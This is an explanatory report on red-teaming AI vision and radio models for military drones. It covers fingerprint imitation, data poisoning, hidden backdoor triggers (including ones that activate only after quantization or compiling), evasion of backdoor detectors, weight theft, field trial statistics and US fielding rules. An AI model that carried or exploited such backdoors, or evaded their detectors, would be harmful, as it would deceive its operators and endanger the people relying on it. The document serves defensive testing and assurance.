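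Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Replicating the Signature*, assumed an attacker with much less access, who could not reach the victim's receiver or classifier and could only listen to the target device with a separate radio. They tested the attack on Bluetooth devices, both by feeding signals into the classifier and by transmitting them with and without a clear line of sight. They report that their method beat earlier ones by more than 80% in targeted success. The imitation can also carry a message of the attacker's choice, so checking for repeated messages would not expose it.

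Such a test needs two controls. The red team should first transmit from the attacking radio without imitation, because a classifier with no "none of these" option may label it as the friendly radio anyway. It should also measure how often the model recognises the real device on the same day. If the model accepts the imitation in 45% of attempts and the genuine radio in only 50%, the main problem is the model's poor accuracy. Since an imitation can defeat the fingerprint, a vehicle should not treat a radio as friendly based on the fingerprint alone. A cryptographic key would be a stronger check, as long as the opponent has not captured it.

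### Evidence from small vehicles

The best-known public trials of radio equipment on small unmanned vehicles are the US Navy's annual Silent Swarm exercises in Michigan. The first, in August 2022, involved more than 150 specialists and 17 technologies, according to NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships and their combat systems. Teams tested whether their communications worked and then tried to disrupt them. *NSWC Crane Holds Silent Swarm 2024 to Encourage Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations Experimentation* (Jamison, 2024) reports that the 2024 exercise included 50 technologies. One team combined a boat, an aircraft and an underwater vehicle, each with its own radio equipment.

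In the 2025 Silent Swarm exercise, swarms attacked and defended sites on Lake Huron while all sides collected data (Alpena CRTC, *Silent Swarm 25 brings innovation, experimentation to Alpena*). The fifth Silent Swarm exercise was scheduled for 13 to 24 July 2026 (*U.S. Navy Silent Swarm 26 Exercise to get underway at Michigan NADWC*, 2026).

These accounts do not give detection rates, false-alarm rates or numbers of attack attempts, and they do not specify how many of the technologies used machine learning. The format also suits development better than measurement. Seawaves reports that participants in 2022 could change their code or tactics between runs, so a success rate for the whole event would have combined results from several versions of the same system.

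The published attack experiments report exact error rates, but only for simulations or for radios on the ground, usually indoors. A flying receiver is also affected by its own motors and transmitters, changing reflections and small frequency shifts from its movement. A team can measure the combined effect by flying repeatedly past known transmitters. It should alternate between passes with no added signal, with plain noise, and with a computed signal received at the same power as the noise, and log the SNR on every pass.

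## Testing the training and update chain for tampering

Patches, paint and interfering signals change what the vehicle's sensors receive, but not the model itself. An opponent could also alter the model before it reaches the vehicle, or copy it afterwards. SABER's list of entry points includes the training database and the development computers. The table below follows a model package through the whole chain.

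| Handover | What an opponent could do | What the opponent has to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Field recordings enter the data store | Stage misleading scenes, or alter stored files | A place where the drones film, or the store |
| People or software label the images | Leave out boxes or change classes | A labelling company or one of its accounts |
| Developers buy or download pretrained weights | Supply weights with hidden behaviour | A model that the team is likely to choose |
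| Developers compress and compile the network | Change its behaviour during conversion | The conversion tool, or the earlier training |
| The update server sends out the package | Replace it, or send an outdated one | The server, the signing key or the link |
| A vehicle fails to return | Copy the weights or experiment with the model | The wreck |

*Position*, a conference paper on the supply chain of downloadable models, reports that attackers have already exploited some weaknesses of this kind. The experiments below measure what tampering can do to a model, not how often it happens to models on military vehicles.

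### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Poisoning means putting false or misleading examples into the training data. It can make a model worse overall, which ordinary tests would reveal, or it can create a backdoor. A backdoored model works normally until a trigger appears in an image, such as a particular sticker or piece of clothing, and then makes the mistake the attacker chose. Ordinary test images do not contain the trigger, so the test score barely changes. Unlike an adversarial patch, the trigger can be an everyday object, because the model has learned to respond to it.

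In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) used a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, which cost about $3.50, as the trigger for a backdoor that hides the wearer. They added 502 pictures in which the wearer had no bounding box, about 3% of the training data, and 50 more taken under difficult conditions. A YOLOv3 detector then missed the wearer in 83 to 100% of frames, depending on the video. Its mAP on ordinary pictures was 86.1%, compared with 86.2% for a version trained on clean data. The detector found wearers again when they walked away from the camera and the bear was out of sight.

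The wearer was never more than 10 metres from the camera. In the quadrotor's preprocessed image, a shirt half a metre wide would be about 5 pixels wide at 50 metres and 1 pixel wide at 250 metres. A trigger for that drone would have to be much larger, such as a whole truck of a particular colour.

Other experiments found poisoning much harder. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested poisoning on 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. The trigger was a coloured patch meant to make the detector label everything as a truck. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) tried to make detectors miss traffic signs, and tested the attack on pictures of real signs with a physical trigger. In the table, ordinary accuracy is the F1 score for military vehicles and the strict mAP for signs.

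| Detector and task | What the attacker controlled | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy (clean model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, military vehicles | 20% of the data | 5–10% | 88–92% (95%) |
| YOLOv3, military vehicles | 40% of the data | 35–52% | 62–75% (94%) |
| YOLOv5, traffic signs | Data only, using an existing method | 21–38% | 54–55% (61%) |
| YOLOv5, traffic signs | Data and training process | 66–69% | 55–57% (61%) |

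With 40% of the data poisoned, the military detector became so inaccurate that its owner would probably notice. Liezenga and colleagues also found that the models often classified pictures without the trigger patch as trucks at a similar or higher rate than pictures with it. Part of the attack's apparent success therefore came from the false labels in general, so a tester should always measure the same error without the trigger.

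The difference between 3% and 40% probably has several causes. The T-shirt was on the person who was to disappear, whereas the patch sat in a corner of the picture and had to change the label of every object in it. The military dataset was also small. The detector's design also matters. Poisoned data alone did not work well on Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, but Ma and colleagues raised the average success rate to as much as 94% by also controlling the training. Whoever trains the model is therefore a greater risk than someone who can only add pictures, so a team that outsources training should examine the training supplier first.

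*On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested backdoor attacks using video from cars and flying drones. The usual poisoning method, which pastes triggers into images digitally, did not produce effective attacks in the real world, but a method adapted to object detectors did. Dunnett and colleagues adapted the latter method to make the detector miss signs. With YOLOv5, it succeeded on about half of the real signs but lowered the detector's mAP by 15 points.

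An attack's success rate can also overstate its effect, because a detector can return two boxes for one object. In one of Dunnett and colleagues' tests on everyday photographs, an older attack produced the false label for 99% of objects, but the detector still reported the correct label for 76%, so an operator would often see both.

Backdoor triggers can be inconspicuous. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) used a mug as a trigger, and the backdoor in *Phantom* responds to the way objects interact. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports a test in which a physical trigger caused a small unmanned ground vehicle to misidentify a right turn as a left turn.

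### Field recordings as a way in

If a team retrains its model on video from recent flights, an opponent can tamper with the training images by altering what the drones film, without access to the data store. Liezenga and colleagues describe this kind of attack on military models, in which an adversary attaches patches to buildings or vehicles that it expects the other side to record.

The opponent cannot easily control the labels. If a person draws a box around a truck with a strange marking, the picture teaches the model to find such trucks. The danger is greater when the current model labels the new images, because a truck that it misses enters the training set as background, and the next version learns to ignore it more reliably. Human labelling does not fully protect the model, however, since Doan and colleagues report successful backdoors even with correct labels.

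Removing near-duplicates also helps here. In a training set of 10,000 images, 3% is 300 images, which a drone can film in ten seconds. Without the near-duplicates, the opponent has to get its pattern into many separate scenes.

*AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US NSA with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, calls for repeating verification whenever new data enter a model. It also suggests that slow changes in a model's performance are probably drift and that abrupt ones are more likely an attack. This is a weak guide for small vehicles, because the first snowfall can change performance abruptly and an opponent can alter the data slowly, for example by repainting one truck a week.

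Public data carry a similar risk. Some image collections are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can change the picture behind it. NSA estimates that poisoning such a collection costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. A drone team that never uses the collection may still download weights trained on it. When Ma and colleagues tested this route, the backdoor survived further training on new classes and hid the person wearing the trigger in 78% of cases on average.

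### Behaviour that appears only after compression

Quantizing an approved network changes its weights slightly, so the quantized network gives the same outputs as the original on most inputs, but not all. Someone who controls the training can use this difference to plant a backdoor that is inactive in the approved network and active in the quantized one.

A backdoor can be largely inactive in a full-precision model and become effective when the model is converted to lower precision. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), the trigger for an image classifier worked on 9 to 29% of pictures at full precision and on 96 to 100% after conversion to 4 bits. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), a backdoor that was dormant at 32 bits succeeded more than 90% of the time at 8 bits. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes the same effect with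 the default settings of two widely used conversion tools, so the software need not be faulty. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) instead starts with a clean network and plants the backdoor through a tampered conversion tool.

Compiling, which translates a network into fast code for a particular processor, can have a similar result without quantization. Compilers change the order of calculations, and computers round after each step. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if the computer adds from left to right, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, exploited such differences with three unmodified compilers. Before compilation, four backdoor detectors found nothing and the trigger did no better than chance, but after compilation the trigger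 worked every time.

They also found inputs that changed label after compiling in 31 of 100 popular models that nobody had tampered with. They had searched for inputs where two labels had almost equal scores, so the figure does not mean that ordinary pictures often change label. In an earlier check with 100 random inputs per model, every label stayed the same. By the 3/n rule, that result still allows a disagreement rate of up to about 3%, and random inputs would not contain a trigger.

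Most of these experiments used classifiers on small images, so success rates for object detectors on drones are uncertain. As in the accuracy tests, the red team has to test the package that will fly. It should also keep the full-precision version, because backdoor detection can fail on compressed networks. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested five defences on two image datasets. Together, the defences detected 20% of backdoors at full precision and none at 8 bits, while the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time.

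### What a captured vehicle gives away

Encrypting the weights makes them harder to copy from a captured drone, but a drone that starts without a password has to carry the key, and it has to decrypt the weights to use them.

An opponent can also try to infer protected weights from the computer's power consumption or radio emissions, which vary slightly with the numbers it processes. This is still difficult. *Guess My Weight* (2026), published in October, presents a method for recovering a single 32-bit weight, and a detector such as YOLO11m has about 20 million. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) found no earlier attack that had recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from a small onboard computer. However, *Kraken* (2026) points out that if developers change only a small part of a public model, an opponent needs to recover only that part.

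*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to steal a model's weights without capturing the device. A circuit hidden in the device's hardware leaks the weights bit by bit through its normal radio traffic, and a nearby receiver collects them. The attacker first has to get the circuit into the hardware, so the threat comes mainly from states with access to the supply chain.

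Even if the encryption is perfect, an opponent that captures a vehicle can use its model as a black box and try out disguises on its own trucks. A red team should therefore test a captured vehicle with the power off, while running, and as a black box, without trying to open it. If the black-box test yields a reliable disguise, better encryption will not solve the problem.

### Checks between the data store and the vehicle

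No single check covers the whole chain.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Files that someone added or changed after recording | A staged scene filmed by a genuine drone |
| Bill of materials | Every package that contains a component later found to be bad | Components that a supplier did not declare |
| Cryptographic signature | Changes after signing | A backdoor that was there before signing, or a stolen key |
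| Verified start-up | Altered software or model files on the vehicle | Changes in memory after start-up, and altered chips |
| Quarantine and sampling | Wrong labels and conspicuous patches | Rare or ordinary-looking triggers |
| Comparison with the approved file | A wrong or altered copy | A fault in the approved file |

Provenance records list where each file came from and who changed it. NSA recommends a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not remove them. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies a format developed for photographs and video to datasets, software and models. A provenance record can be correct even when the data is misleading, such as a recording of an inflatable truck that looks real.

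A bill of materials lists the datasets, pretrained weights, and versions of the training and conversion tools used to make a package. If a downloaded model turns out to have a backdoor, the owner can look up which vehicles carry models derived from it. The list may be missing anything that suppliers didn't declare. NSA advises buyers to track the training data behind each line of models and to consider requiring formal certification that it contains no known compromised data. A supplier can honestly certify poisoned data if nobody has discovered the poisoning.

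To sign a package, software computes its hash, a short code that changes if any bit of the file changes. The person approving the package signs the hash with a secret key, and the vehicle recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that signs and verifies models of any format and size. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) then turned the signature format into a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports its integration into model libraries run by Nvidia and Google. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, a project of the standards body OASIS, aims for tamper-proof records of the information that accompanies a model.

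A signature proves who approved a file and that it has not changed since, but not that the model behaves well. The signature also has to cover the entire package. If it covers only the weights, an opponent could raise the confidence threshold in the settings file to 0.99, and the system would miss nearly every vehicle it is meant to detect. Quantizing the model changes the file, so the team has to sign it again afterwards. An outdated package still has a valid signature, so the unmanned vehicle needs a list of versions it may accept, including any the owner keeps for rollback.

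With verified start-up, the hardware uses a stored key to check the first piece of software, which checks the next, and so on up to the model package. If a check fails, the vehicle either does not start or loads a known good copy. The owner has to decide which, because the mission also fails if a harmless storage error keeps the vehicle from starting.

New data should stay in quarantine until somebody has examined a sample. If 3% of a batch is poisoned, a random sample of 100 images has a 95% chance of containing at least one poisoned image. If reviewers recognise only one in five poisoned images, their chance of noticing any in the sample falls to 45%. If only 0.1% of the batch is poisoned, the chance is 10% even for reviewers who recognise every poisoned image.

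Software can screen the whole batch. Liezenga and colleagues trained a network to compress and rebuild ordinary photographs, then flagged images containing a region that it rebuilt badly. On their military pictures, the area under the ROC curve was 0.94, where 1 is perfect. If the scores for clean and patched images form bell curves of equal width, the method would find about 45% of patched images while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. The test used conspicuous patches, so a trigger such as a plain T-shirt or a truck's colour would probably go undetected. The NSA advises against storing suspicious data, while Liezenga and colleagues want to keep them because they reveal what an opponent is trying. A separate store that no training software can read would serve both purposes.

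Finally, the owner compares the file on the vehicle with the approved one. A compromised onboard computer could report the expected hash even if it is running a different file, so technicians should occasionally remove the storage and read it on another machine.

### How well backdoor detectors work

The most extensive evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2019. Outside teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when there are comparable reference models, so it could suit drones if the owner can train enough references. Trigger inversion searches for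 an input pattern that causes the suspected mistake. It was arguably more successful, but it takes far more computation.

Trigger inversion can also find patterns that nobody planted. A background shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, can act as a natural trojan, which an opponent may be able to exploit like a planted one. A positive result is therefore a reason to reject or repair the model, but weak evidence of sabotage. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and Reese and colleagues regard completely removing a backdoor as an unsolved problem. Dunnett and colleagues tried to remove their backdoor by further training on 50 or 100 clean images, but in most cases the trigger still made more than 40% of signs disappear.

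Attackers who expect a detector can often weaken it. *TED-LaST* (2025) describes how they evade three well-known methods that examine individual inputs, by making triggered pictures look more like clean ones to the detector. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), however, an attacker who knew the defence succeeded 99.99% of the time without it in place and 0% with it. That defence works during training, so it cannot help an owner who buys a finished model, and the test used tiny pictures with one object each.

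Checking for triggers in flight is harder still. One method, TRACE, repeatedly changes the background around an object and looks for suspiciously stable detections. Each change requires another run of the detector, but the quadrotor has only 9 milliseconds to spare per frame. A team could use such a method on recorded video after landing.

The red team can measure how well these checks work together by planting changes in an isolated copy of the chain. It might alter some labels, submit a staged recording, change a threshold, send an outdated package, and insert a backdoored network under a valid signature. If the checks catch 17 of 20 planted changes, the 95% interval for the catch rate is 64 to 95%, but the three misses matter more than the rate. If all three were signed packages with backdoors, the owner should spend the next month on testing behaviour instead of buying a stronger signing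 system.

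## Running the field trial and deciding whether to field the model

A field trial tests the vehicle, the model and the crew together while a red team tries to make the mission fail. An official then decides whether the model may enter service, based partly on the results.

### The Robust Artificial Intelligence Test Event

Since 2023 the US Navy has held the Robust Artificial Intelligence Test Event (RAITE), where outside teams attack and defend AI in realistic surroundings. The Crane division of the Naval Surface Warfare Center (NSWC Crane), a Navy laboratory in Indiana, organises the event.

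The first event took place from 25 to 28 September 2023 at the Muscatatuck Training Center, with nearly 50 people. *NSWC Crane hosts first Robust Artificial Intelligence Test Event* (Gray, 2023) describes a scenario in which intruders tried to get into a company's headquarters while others hacked its security system. The blue team used person-detection models to track the intruders, and the red team tried to prevent this. A purple team observed both sides and measured the results, a job that a white team does in some other exercises.

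The detectors ran with and without attacks, so the purple team could compare the two, but the Navy's account gives no detection rates. Red teams got immediate feedback, devised new attacks and used them during the same event. Like the Silent Swarm exercises, this format is better for finding weaknesses than for measuring them. Tim Kelley, one of the event's leaders, said outsiders are useful because development teams test a model under their own assumptions, which leaves many weaknesses hidden until deployment.

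The second event, from 21 to 25 October 2024, added air, ground and water vehicles, models that combine several kinds of data, and attacks on critical infrastructure. *NSWC Crane looks to expand its AI efforts through annual RAITE event* (Gray, 2024) describes a swarm of cheap robots from the University of Notre Dame, controlled partly by large language models. The swarm adjusted its image recognition under different attacks while searching for a homemade bomb. The article does not give the number of attempts or how often the robots found the bomb.

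In March, NSWC Crane asked for participants for the 2025 event. The notice, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *Navy RFI*, adds a scenario for testing language models. Earlier scenarios covered combined sensor data, computer networks and cooperation between unmanned vehicles. One participant said more than 50 organisations were selected, according to Intelligence Community News' *Greystones Group to join RAITE 2025*. Another, Chronos Operations, planned to defend a language model on a small computer and to analyse data for the purple team across scenarios, according to Collins's *Chronos Operations Joins NAVWAR-Hosted AI Evaluation Event RAITE 2025*. The company would therefore have helped to grade its own defence, unless somebody else scored that scenario.

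These are only plans. In August 2026, the newest RAITE story in NAVSEA's list of AI news was still about the 2024 event.

### The University of Florida log

A University of Florida team kept a more detailed record of the 2024 event, covering 51 attacks in 20 scenarios and 119,457 images. Its detectors had to find ground robots and small drones while the attackers, mostly from Navy organisations, used simple materials. They tried smoke, lasers, netting, blankets and cotton balls that imitated snow, and they put sunglasses in front of the lens and a bag of glitter near it. An attacker can throw a blanket over their own robot without access to the camera, but needs that access to put sunglasses in front of it.

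The team's log lists what the attackers tried, but not how well it worked. It contains no detection rates, and the columns for attack detection and tracking are empty. Somebody could still count the misses, because 48 of the 51 entries list an output video, but they would also need similar videos without an attack for comparison. A few entries might serve, because they record ordinary situations, such as two robots together or a drone in front of trees. The log therefore contains somewhat fewer than 51 real attacks.

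The log doesn't show which of the two detector designs is more robust, because the team tested them mostly against different attacks. It used Faster R-CNN on the first day and YOLO11x, a large YOLO model, on the next two. Only one entry, an infrared recording of drones in smoke, lists both. The recorded times are also too rough to show when an attack began. On 23 October, six entries share the time 2:55 p.m. and eleven share 3:10 p.m.

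The number of images overstates how much independent data there is. If they all come from the 51 recordings, each recording supplied about 2,300 images, or 78 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. With a within-recording correlation of 0.5, the full set is worth about 100 independent images. Most entries used an ordinary webcam, and the robots and drones were the targets. Even complete scores would be a weak guide to how well a model works with a vibrating camera on a drone 250 metres from a truck.

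### Matched flights in random order

Suppose the owner of the search quadrotor wants to know how often smoke makes its missions fail. A mission succeeds if the crew finds a parked truck within ten minutes. Some missions will fail in clear air too, so the trial needs flights with and without smoke.

The white team plans the flights in pairs, with both flights in the same hour, over similar ground, and with the truck equally far from the start. The truck has to move between flights because a crew that has just found it would know where to look. A coin toss decides which flight gets the smoke. If the smoke always came second, its effect would be mixed with the effects of a hotter computer and a more practised crew.

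The crew should not learn the result of the toss, so the red team drives to its position before every flight, even when it will not release smoke.

During the flight, the red team logs when the smoke starts and stops, where it is released and how it drifts. The quadrotor logs its position, its detections and the version of its model package. All the clocks have to agree, because at 20 frames per second, a three-second error would mislabel 60 frames at the start of the attack.

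Some missions will fail before the attack begins, perhaps because the radio link breaks. The main result should still include every flight in the group the coin toss assigned it to. The same faults also occur on flights without smoke, where they count as failures, so dropping them only from the smoke group would make the attack look weaker. The report can list early failures separately.

### Forty missions

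Suppose 16 of 20 missions succeed without smoke and 9 of 20 with it. The success rate falls from 80% to 45%, or by 35 percentage points. For two independent groups with success rates p₁ and p₂ and n₁ and n₂ missions, an approximate 95% interval for the fall is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

Here the interval is 35 ± 28, or about 7 to 63 points. The formula is rough for small trials, and a method that combines the Wilson intervals of the two groups gives 5 to 58. By either method, the smoke probably does harm, but the interval is too wide to show whether that harm is minor or severe.

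The pairs contain more information. Suppose both flights succeeded in eight pairs, only the flight without smoke in eight, only the flight with smoke in one, and neither in three. If b and c are the numbers of pairs in which only one flight succeeded, and n is the number of pairs, the interval is

(b − c)/n ± (1.96/n) √(b + c − (b − c)²/n),

which runs from 10 to 60 points. Pairing makes the interval a little narrower at no extra cost, because a difficult hour or place affects both flights.

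The team would need about 157 independent missions in each group to measure the fall to within 10 percentage points either way. Few programmes can run that many, so most have to accept a wider interval or do part of the work on recorded images. A small trial can also miss a real effect. If the smoke really lowered success from 80% to 65%, a trial with 20 missions in each group would have only about a 19% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. A finding of "no significant effect" in such a trial is therefore not evidence that the model resists smoke.

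The thousands of frames from each flight don't increase the number of missions. They are useful for finding out why a mission failed.

### Writing up a finding

A developer who reads only "vulnerable to smoke" can't reproduce the failure, and the person who approves the model can't judge how serious it is. A usable finding could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | Smoke between the quadrotor and a parked truck makes missions fail |
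| Tested version | The exact model package, camera and onboard computer |
| Opponent | Drivers with smoke equipment and no knowledge of the model |
| Conditions | Daylight, farmland, bare ground, 100 to 200 metres, light wind |
| Result | 16 of 20 missions succeeded without smoke and 9 of 20 with it; interval for the fall 10 to 60 points |
| Point of failure | In eight of the 11 failures the detector lost the truck; in three it marked the truck but the crew overlooked the mark |
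| Not tested | Night, snow, the thermal channel |

The right repair depends on where the failure occurred. Training on smoky images may help in the first eight cases, but not in the other three, where the crew needed a clearer display or more practice. The finding mentions only daylight, so without the last row readers might assume that the model works at night.

### Why the repair needs fresh attacks

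Suppose the developers add smoky images to the training data and produce a new version. The team flies 20 missions in each of four conditions.

| Version | Attack | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Original smoke | 10 of 20 |
| Repaired | Original smoke | 16 of 20 |
| Repaired | Darker smoke from another direction | 11 of 20 |
| Repaired | None | 16 of 20 |

Without the third row, the repair would seem complete. The repaired model may work in only one kind of smoke, and an opponent can easily use another. The gap between 16 and 11 could be chance, since its interval runs from −3 to 53 points. The team should therefore fly more missions with new smoke before it rejects the repair.

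Testers fly the old version again because teams tend to repair whatever scored worst, and some of the worst scores were partly bad luck. Those scores would probably improve on a second test even if nobody had changed the model. In this example, the old version completed ten missions the second time, up from nine, so luck explains little of the new version's improvement.

The fourth row checks that the repair hasn't made the model worse in clear air.

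Retesting also gives an unfit model more chances to pass by luck. If the model has a 5% chance of passing one trial, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent trials. A developer who keeps making small changes and retesting may eventually pass without having improved anything. The final report therefore has to include the number of attempts as well as the last result.

### Field, limit or hold back

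The owner has three choices.

| Decision | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Field | The model meets its statement of operating conditions, and the attacks that work are unlikely where it will fly |
| Field with limits | The failures occur in conditions that the crew can recognise and avoid |
| Hold back | The model fails in common conditions, or in ways that the crew would not notice |

A limit is useful only if the crew can tell when it applies. A rule against relying on the model in smoke is workable because anyone can see smoke in the video. But the crew may miss an adversarial patch or mistake it for a tarpaulin, so they can't reliably follow a rule against using the model near one. The only practical limit is then on where the drone may fly, or against whom.

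The trial can help set such a limit. If a share q of missions meets smoke, the expected success rate is 80% − 35q points. If the unit needs at least 70%, the quadrotor is good enough as long as no more than about 29% of missions meet smoke. If the true fall is 63 points, the upper end of the first interval, the limit drops to 16%. A cautious owner would therefore approve the model for areas where opponents use smoke on fewer than about one mission in six. This limit still assumes that the 80% is exact, although it too comes from only 20 missions.

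Somebody then has to accept the remaining risk in writing. The record should contain the success rates with their intervals, the open findings, the untested conditions, the limits on use, and the date the approval expires. It should also list events that end the approval early, such as the loss of a drone in an opponent's territory. The person who signs should be responsible for the missions rather than the development schedule, because delays mainly affect the developer, while the crew bears the consequences of a bad model.

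### What the US rules require

The main American rule for armed systems is DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to the search quadrotor. The directive requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon works in realistic surroundings against opponents who adapt and use practicable countermeasures, and a trial without a red team would hardly satisfy that requirement.

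An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", so someone has to judge whether a retrained model needs a new review.

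Some weapons are exempt from this senior review. One exemption covers systems that defend a staffed installation against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. Exempt weapons still need testing and approval through the ordinary channels.

DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, applies more widely and covers unarmed systems that use AI. The Department of Defense wrote it mainly for models trained on labelled examples, which include most vision and radio-signal models. It excludes generative AI until test methods mature, so it is of little use for a swarm like Notre Dame's. Testers must consider how compression affects a model and keep testing after the system enters service. They must also allow for the fact that training twice on the same data can produce two different models, so a good trial result applies only to the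 model package tested.

On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required an updated version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. Anyone relying on the 2023 text needs to check whether it has been replaced, and anyone planning a programme of several years should expect the rules to change before it ends.

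Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons went through the review.

### The Bumblebee V2 assessment

A recent American trial before a fielding decision involves the Bumblebee V2, a quadcopter that destroys small hostile drones by flying into them. Its maker, Perennial Autonomy, has added a vision model that finds and tracks the hostile drone. The buyer is Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation.

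Twenty paratroopers first tried the prototype interceptor drones on 22 April 2026 at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. In the Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401, Paratroopers Test New Counter-UAS* (2026), Sergeant Major Kellen Rowley of the task force said the drone could lock on to another drone and engage it autonomously. The first formal three-week assessment ended in July at Fort Benning, Georgia, where soldiers of the 75th Ranger Regiment flew the interceptors against small drones.

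Reporters watched intercept attempts on 8 July. Janes' *Bumblebee V2 UAS incorporates upgrades for air-to-air intercepts* (2026) describes successful intercepts, but also a low-altitude attempt in which the interceptor locked on to its target and then lost it. In a handful of cases, it narrowly missed the other drone before eventually hitting it. An operator said the model has trouble picking out a drone against trees and does better against blue sky. Rowley saw "marked improvement" but said the technology was "definitely not there yet".

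The task force's director, Brigadier General Matthew Ross, sounded more confident. *Rangers assess Bumblebee V2 at Fort Benning for homeland defense* (Scher, 2026) quotes him calling the drone a "reliable interceptor". Neither account gives the number of attempts or hits, so readers can't check either description. Separate hit rates for targets seen against trees and against sky would be more useful than an overall rate. If the difference is large, the task force could limit the interceptor to targets above the treeline, but opponents would soon notice and could fly lower.

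Lieutenant Colonel Alex Morse, who handles acquisition for the task force, reported significant improvement between the first and ninth weeks of evaluation in 2026. In that time the company changed the software in response to soldiers' comments, but the location and units also changed. Flying the April and July versions side by side would show how much of the improvement came from the software.

The task force used experienced pilots in July to remove one source of variation and see how well the automation performed. But a skilled pilot can correct the model's mistakes without anyone noticing, and Rowley mentioned that operators still make small speed adjustments in the final approach. He wants novices to fly next because he thinks the drone's main advantage is that it doesn't need an expert pilot. Having novices fly some intercepts with target recognition on and some with it off would measure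 that advantage most clearly.

The assessment was not a final fielding decision. Morse's team would recommend either more work at the same level or a move to tests in several places with different services (Roaten, 2026, *JIATF 401 evaluating production decision for air-to-air interceptor*). *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* (Defense Daily, 2026) reports that operators and Army officials considered further development necessary before production. A contract worth up to $500 million was already in place, but it covers three kinds of drone, and the task force had placed no orders under it by 8 July.

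When the Bumblebee guards a base under an operator's supervision, it probably falls under the directive's exemption for defending installations. The task force could then field it without the senior officials' signatures, so the quality of the task force's own trials matters more.

### The cost of waiting

Soldiers do without the equipment while it is being tested, and an opponent may have changed tactics by the time the report is ready. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has acted on this argument. He issued a memo in November 2026 to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approvals for buying and fielding weapons against drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). In September he launched Project Agincourt to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. Its leaders still plan to rely on evidence, and MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition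 Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their promise that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems survive.

In a letter about the planned revision of the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a foreign adversary could trigger an incident by manipulating "hastily fielded systems", and that the United States might lose access to bases or airspace as a result. FAS's *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that standard tests, including red-teaming before purchase, would make rapid buying more reliable. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policy, was less alarmed about the White House memorandum, telling Breaking Defense that it contained more continuity than change.

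A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose two hostile drones a week reach a base, and the existing defence stops half of them. A new interceptor would replace that defence. There is a 75% chance that it works properly and stops 80% of the drones, and a 25% chance that it has a hidden fault and stops only 30%. A six-week trial would reveal the fault.

If the base skips the trial, a sound interceptor lets through 0.6 fewer drones a week than the old defence, and a faulty one lets through 0.4 more. On average, 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.35 fewer drones get through each week, or 2.1 fewer over the six weeks. After that, the possible fault lets through an average of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 more drones a week until somebody notices it. Skipping the trial therefore lets through fewer drones than running it if users would notice the fault within 27 weeks of fielding, and more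 if they would take longer.

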